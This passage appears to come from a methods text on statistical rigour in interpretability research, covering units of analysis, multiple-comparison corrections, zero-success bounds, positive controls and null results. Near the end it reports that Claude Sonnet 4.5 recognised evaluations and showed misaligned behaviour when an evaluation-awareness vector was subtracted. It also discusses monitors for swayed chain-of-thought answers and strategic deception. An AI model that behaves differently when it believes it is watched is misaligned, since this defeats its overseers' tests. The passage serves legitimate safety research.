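The adviser's concept effects on the eight tasks are 31, 27, 24, 22, 20, 18, 14 and 4 points. Their mean is 20 and their standard deviation is 8.3, which gives a 95% interval for the mean of about 13 to 27. Suppose that, across the 800 prompts the team used to test the adviser, steering moved 25% of the answers to the safer option and 5% away from it. If the team treated the prompts as independent, the interval would be about 16.5 to 23.5, which is half as wide.

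The wider interval is the right one for a claim about new tasks. The effect tends to be similar across prompts from the same task, so the team would learn little about job offers from another hundred prompts about medical treatments. With one task and 10,000 prompts, the team would know the effect on that task almost exactly, but not how much it varies between tasks. Pseudoreplication is the statistical term for counting such related observations as independent.

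A sign-flip test treats each task as one observation. If the direction had no concept effect, each task's result would be as likely to be negative as positive. Eight results have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of signs, and only the all-positive one gives an average as high as the team observed. The p-value, the chance of so high an average without any effect, is therefore 1/256, or about 0.004. With only four tasks, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/16, or about 0.06, however large the effects were.

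The choice of unit of analysis can change a study's conclusion. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) studied how Mistral-7B predicts demographic groups' answers to opinion surveys, patching activations between 12 pairs of groups with 20 questions per pair. For groups defined by age and political party, a test on the 240 items gave a p-value of 0.0027, while a test on the 12 pairs gave 0.019. The second result was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

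The same problem arises at other levels. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sampled some prompts two or three times and averaged the answers so that each prompt counted once. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) points out that attention heads in the same layer share their inputs, so testing each head separately counts some evidence more than once. For a claim about language models in general, the unit is the model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers with only a few models describe those models rather than generalize to others. The invented team has eight tasks but one model, so it can generalize to similar tasks but not to other models.

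### Correcting for many comparisons

The team does not need to correct its two main tests for multiple comparisons, because its claim requires both characters to pass, which makes a false claim less likely. Correction matters when any one of several results would count as a discovery. Suppose the team also checks five possible side effects, such as hedged recipes and refusals. Three common correction methods compare the p-values, sorted from smallest to largest, with different limits.

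| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of tests, and only the smallest p-value passes. Holm relaxes the limit after each pass and stops at the first failure, so two pass. Both keep the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts every result up to the largest p-value that falls below its own limit, so four pass. Its guarantee is weaker because it controls only the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. It suits a search for side effects that the team will investigate further, while Holm is better for results the team plans to report as findings.

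When a researcher tests many layers and reports the best, the significance test has to correct for that choice. In Robbani's study, patching layer 11 between groups defined by race and political ideology gave a p-value of 0.0020. Robbani had picked layer 11 from earlier results, and the p-value was below the Bonferroni limit for the 12 tests at layers picked this way (0.05/12 = 0.0042). Layer 11 also had the largest effect of all 32 layers for these groups. To test it as the best of 32, Robbani flipped the signs of the 12 pairs in every possible way and recorded the largest effect at any layer each time. Compared with these maximums, the same effect had a p-value of 0.066.

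### What zero successes rule out

Suppose that the team steers the thrill-seeker on 20 prompts and its answer never changes. The true rate of change may still be above zero. If it is p, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no change in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so its upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 0.025:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025

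p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For n = 20, this gives 1 − 0.83 = 0.17, so steering could change the answer on about one prompt in six and the team could still have seen no changes.

| Trials without a success | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 72 | 5% |
| 200 | 1.8% |

Like the gate's intervals, the formula needs independent trials. If 20 prompts are built from only five sentences, the bound may be closer to the 52% for five independent trials than to the 17% for 20. For a perfect score, the corresponding lower bound on the success rate is 0.025^(1/n).

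In the sign-error experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, steering changed none of 72 correct plus signs in Llama, but the true rate of damage could still be as high as 5%. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports that the small model DistilGPT2 got none of 200 arithmetic problems right, and gives an interval from 0 to 0. That interval is too narrow, since the exact upper bound is 1.8%. It apparently comes from resampling the 200 results, which can only give zero when every result is zero.

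The arithmetic result also shows a floor effect. Removing an attention head cannot lower an accuracy that is already zero, so if accuracy stays at zero after an ablation, we cannot tell whether the head matters. When accuracy is near its maximum, steering may change a very wide margin substantially without changing any answers, as it did in Phi. A null result is therefore informative only if the measure could have shown an effect.

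### Checking that the test could have succeeded

*A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (Yang, 2026) shows how a positive control helps to interpret a failure. Yang gave the language model Qwen3-4B short texts about containers that are empty or hold a colour, followed by actions such as "fill with red". If each action changes the model's activations in a fixed way, one map per action, which multiplies the activation h before the action by a matrix W and adds a vector b, should predict the activation after it. The map should also work for containers that Yang did not use to fit it, and applying two maps in turn should predict the result of two actions.

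Yang measured the error of a map A as the distance between its prediction and the model's real activation h′ after the action, relative to how far the activation moved:

error = ‖A(h) − h′‖ / ‖h′ − h‖

A perfect map scores 0, and leaving the activation unchanged scores 1. The threshold for a single action was 0.50.

For the positive control, Yang built artificial activations from the 120 possible orders of five objects, a system whose rules are known exactly. Each action swaps two objects, and by construction a fixed map describes it. The method recovered these maps with errors below 0.0000001 for one action, for two in a row, and for undoing an action. So if the language model fails the test, the cause cannot be faulty code or thresholds too strict for any real map to pass.

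Yang then distorted the artificial system to check that the test would fail when it should. At the strongest distortions, the test failed in 23 of 30 cases, one short of the 24 required in advance. One kind of distortion, a smooth bend in the activations, barely raised the error. Yang therefore describes the calibration as limited. Artificial activations are also much simpler than a language model's, so the method might miss a messy map even though the control shows that it can find a clean one.

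At layer 28 of Qwen3-4B, the colour of a container was both readable and used. A probe identified it 83% of the time, compared with 21% when trained on random labels, and changing the colour in the activations shifted the model's answers. But the maps for single actions had an average error of 0.519, just above the threshold, and applying two of these maps in a row gave an error of 0.811. A single map fitted directly to the two actions together had an error of 0.443, so a map of this kind could describe the combined change fairly well, but combining the separate maps did not produce it.

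After seeing these results, Yang refitted the maps on more data, and the single-action error fell to 0.474. Yang kept the original verdict and labelled the refit descriptive. The refitted maps still failed to combine, with an error of 0.798.

A further test would have checked whether undoing an action returns the activation to where it started. Yang stopped it because the prompts, which were meant to make the model distinguish between no action, one action and two, worked only 49% of the time, and the plan required 80%. The paper does not count this as evidence against the maps. It uses separate labels for different kinds of failure, which the invented team could adopt.

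| Label | Meaning | Example for the risk direction |
|---|---|---|
| Not supported | The test ran and the result missed its mark | The adviser's concept effect is +4 points |
| Not tested | An earlier requirement failed, so the test did not run | The thrill-seeker fails the gate |
| Untestable | The data contain nothing the question could apply to | The question is whether steering reverses the thrill-seeker's safe choices, but it never makes one |
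| Right-censored | The event had not occurred when a fixed budget ran out | The effect has not appeared by the last training checkpoint |

Even "not supported" applies only to the site, method and tasks in the plan, so none of these labels means "false". For Yang, "not supported" does not rule out maps of another form or maps that involve several tokens or layers.

The invented team can build a positive control by training a copy of the model so that a known vector at layer 18 determines which option the copy picks, then running the whole procedure on the copy. If the procedure does not find the vector, or steering with it does not change the copy's choice, a null result in the original model is only weak evidence that it has no such vector.

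### A null result from a behaviour that barely exists

Robbani's first patching test found no effect, and Robbani judged the result uninformative. The model received a description of a person, such as an Asian Hindu, and predicted how such people would answer a survey question. Robbani first replaced the whole description with another one, which moved the predictions by about 0.004, less than 2% of their total error of about 0.37. This left almost no behaviour to explain, so a patch to one, two or three attention heads at the last token could hardly be expected to have a visible effect.

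Robbani then used a stronger intervention, replacing the output of all 32 heads in layer 11 at the tokens stating the person's identity, so that the change could affect every later token. The test used the questions on which each pair of groups disagreed most. For groups defined by age and party, the patch produced 41% of the effect of changing the whole description, but this result did not survive correction. Of the six kinds of groups, only those defined by race and political ideology showed an effect that did, at 42%.

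Some of the remaining null results are more informative than others. For race and religion, changing the whole description moved the predictions by only 0.0026, so there was almost no effect for even the stronger patch to reproduce. For education and income, changing the description had the largest effect, 0.0194, and no layer passed, which is better evidence that no single layer carries this information to the answer. Robbani notes that the model could still hold the information in several layers at once, so patching one might change little.

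### A null result from a behaviour that is easy to see

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) found a clear behaviour but no clear location for it. The researchers asked a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 398 multiple-choice questions. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. When the researchers added a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option, the model switched from the right answer to that option on 48 questions.

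Another language model could detect such switches from the reasoning and the answer. In a test, it was right on all 22 cases, so the formula above gives a lower bound of 84.6% on its accuracy. A rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the test does not show that the written reasoning helped.

Li and colleagues then tried seven patching tests to find a compact site, a small part of the model that controls the switch. In each test, they copied activations from the run without the professor into the run with the professor and calculated the restoration score R. They compared questions on which the answer had switched with questions on which it had not. A search over layers and token positions found places where patching restored more in the switched cases. This advantage disappeared when they patched those places together. It also disappeared when they tested the selected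 places on cases they had not used to select them.

This does not show that the mechanism is spread throughout the model. The search covered only six layers and the last 24 token positions, so it missed the sentence about the professor at the start of the prompt. The seven tests also include no case with a known compact site, so nobody knows whether they would have found one.

Li and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with the comparison group. Suppose that, in a switched case, the margin for the right answer falls from 4 to −2, and a patch raises it back to 1. R is 3/6 = 0.5. In an unswitched case, the margin might fall only from 4.2 to 4.0, and a chance rise of 0.2 would give an R of 1. The patch raised the margin 15 times as much in the switched case, yet the unswitched case has the higher R. Li and colleagues also limited the scores to between 0 and 1, which hides how far a patch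 overshoots. They appropriately conclude only that the behaviour is detectable, but that these methods did not trace it to a compact site.

### Is the standard too costly?

A critic could object that very few studies could meet all these requirements, and some of the practical difficulties are real. Agarwal and colleagues ran no causal tests on a model with 675 billion parameters because the tests would have required too much computation. Rare behaviour also takes many problems to collect. To get 218 sign errors on determinants from Gemma, they had to give it 4,050 problems.

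Computing time is less of an obstacle for smaller models. Robbani ran the whole study on freely available graphics processors. The invented team runs each of the 1,600 prompts for its two characters once without steering, once with the risk direction and once with each of 20 random directions. That makes 35,200 runs, but each needs only a one-letter answer. Writing eight good tasks and checking that both characters behave as intended would probably take far more effort.

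The team can save much of that effort by running the quickest checks first. Swapping the answer letters takes a few minutes. If the effect follows the letter, the team can stop there without writing the eight tasks. It would then report the later tests as "not tested".

A more fundamental reply is that many uses do not require this much understanding. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why his team at Google DeepMind moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to work it can check on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the model showed misaligned behaviour at a rate of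 about 8%. They had computed the vector from a single pair of prompts and only partly understood what it did.

This is a strong argument for using steering to find problems. The intervention exposed behaviour that the ordinary tests had missed, and the researchers could read the resulting transcripts whatever the vector represented. But the argument does not establish that 8% is the rate at which the model would misbehave when it believes nobody is testing it. That would require the vector to remove the model's belief that it is being tested without otherwise changing its behaviour. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty, because the new behaviour could be a side effect of the intervention. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, much of the fall in refusals was a side effect of this kind.

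How much evidence the invented team needs therefore depends on what it wants to say or do.

| Claim or use | Evidence it needs | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Steering reduces risky choices in our product | New prompts from the product, and a check for side effects | What the direction represents |
| A reading along the direction flags risky choices | Accuracy on new cases, compared with a simple rule based on the text | Whether the model uses the direction |
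| The model uses a representation of risk to choose | The full test | Whether other mechanisms exist |
| This is the mechanism behind the model's caution | The full test, and a search for other mechanisms that would do the same | Whether other models work the same way |

Li and colleagues similarly consider their evidence sufficient for using the monitor to flag swayed answers on cases like those they tested, but not for showing students the written reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer.

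The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability by a chosen practical measure. Google DeepMind accepts part of the danger, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and fail on strategic deception. The risk direction could fail in the same way. If it works in a product only because risky options there usually lack the word "guaranteed", it will stop working when the wording changes. Practical success is enough while conditions stay close to those the team tested. A developer who expects the direction to work under new conditions is relying on what it represents, and needs evidence of what that is.
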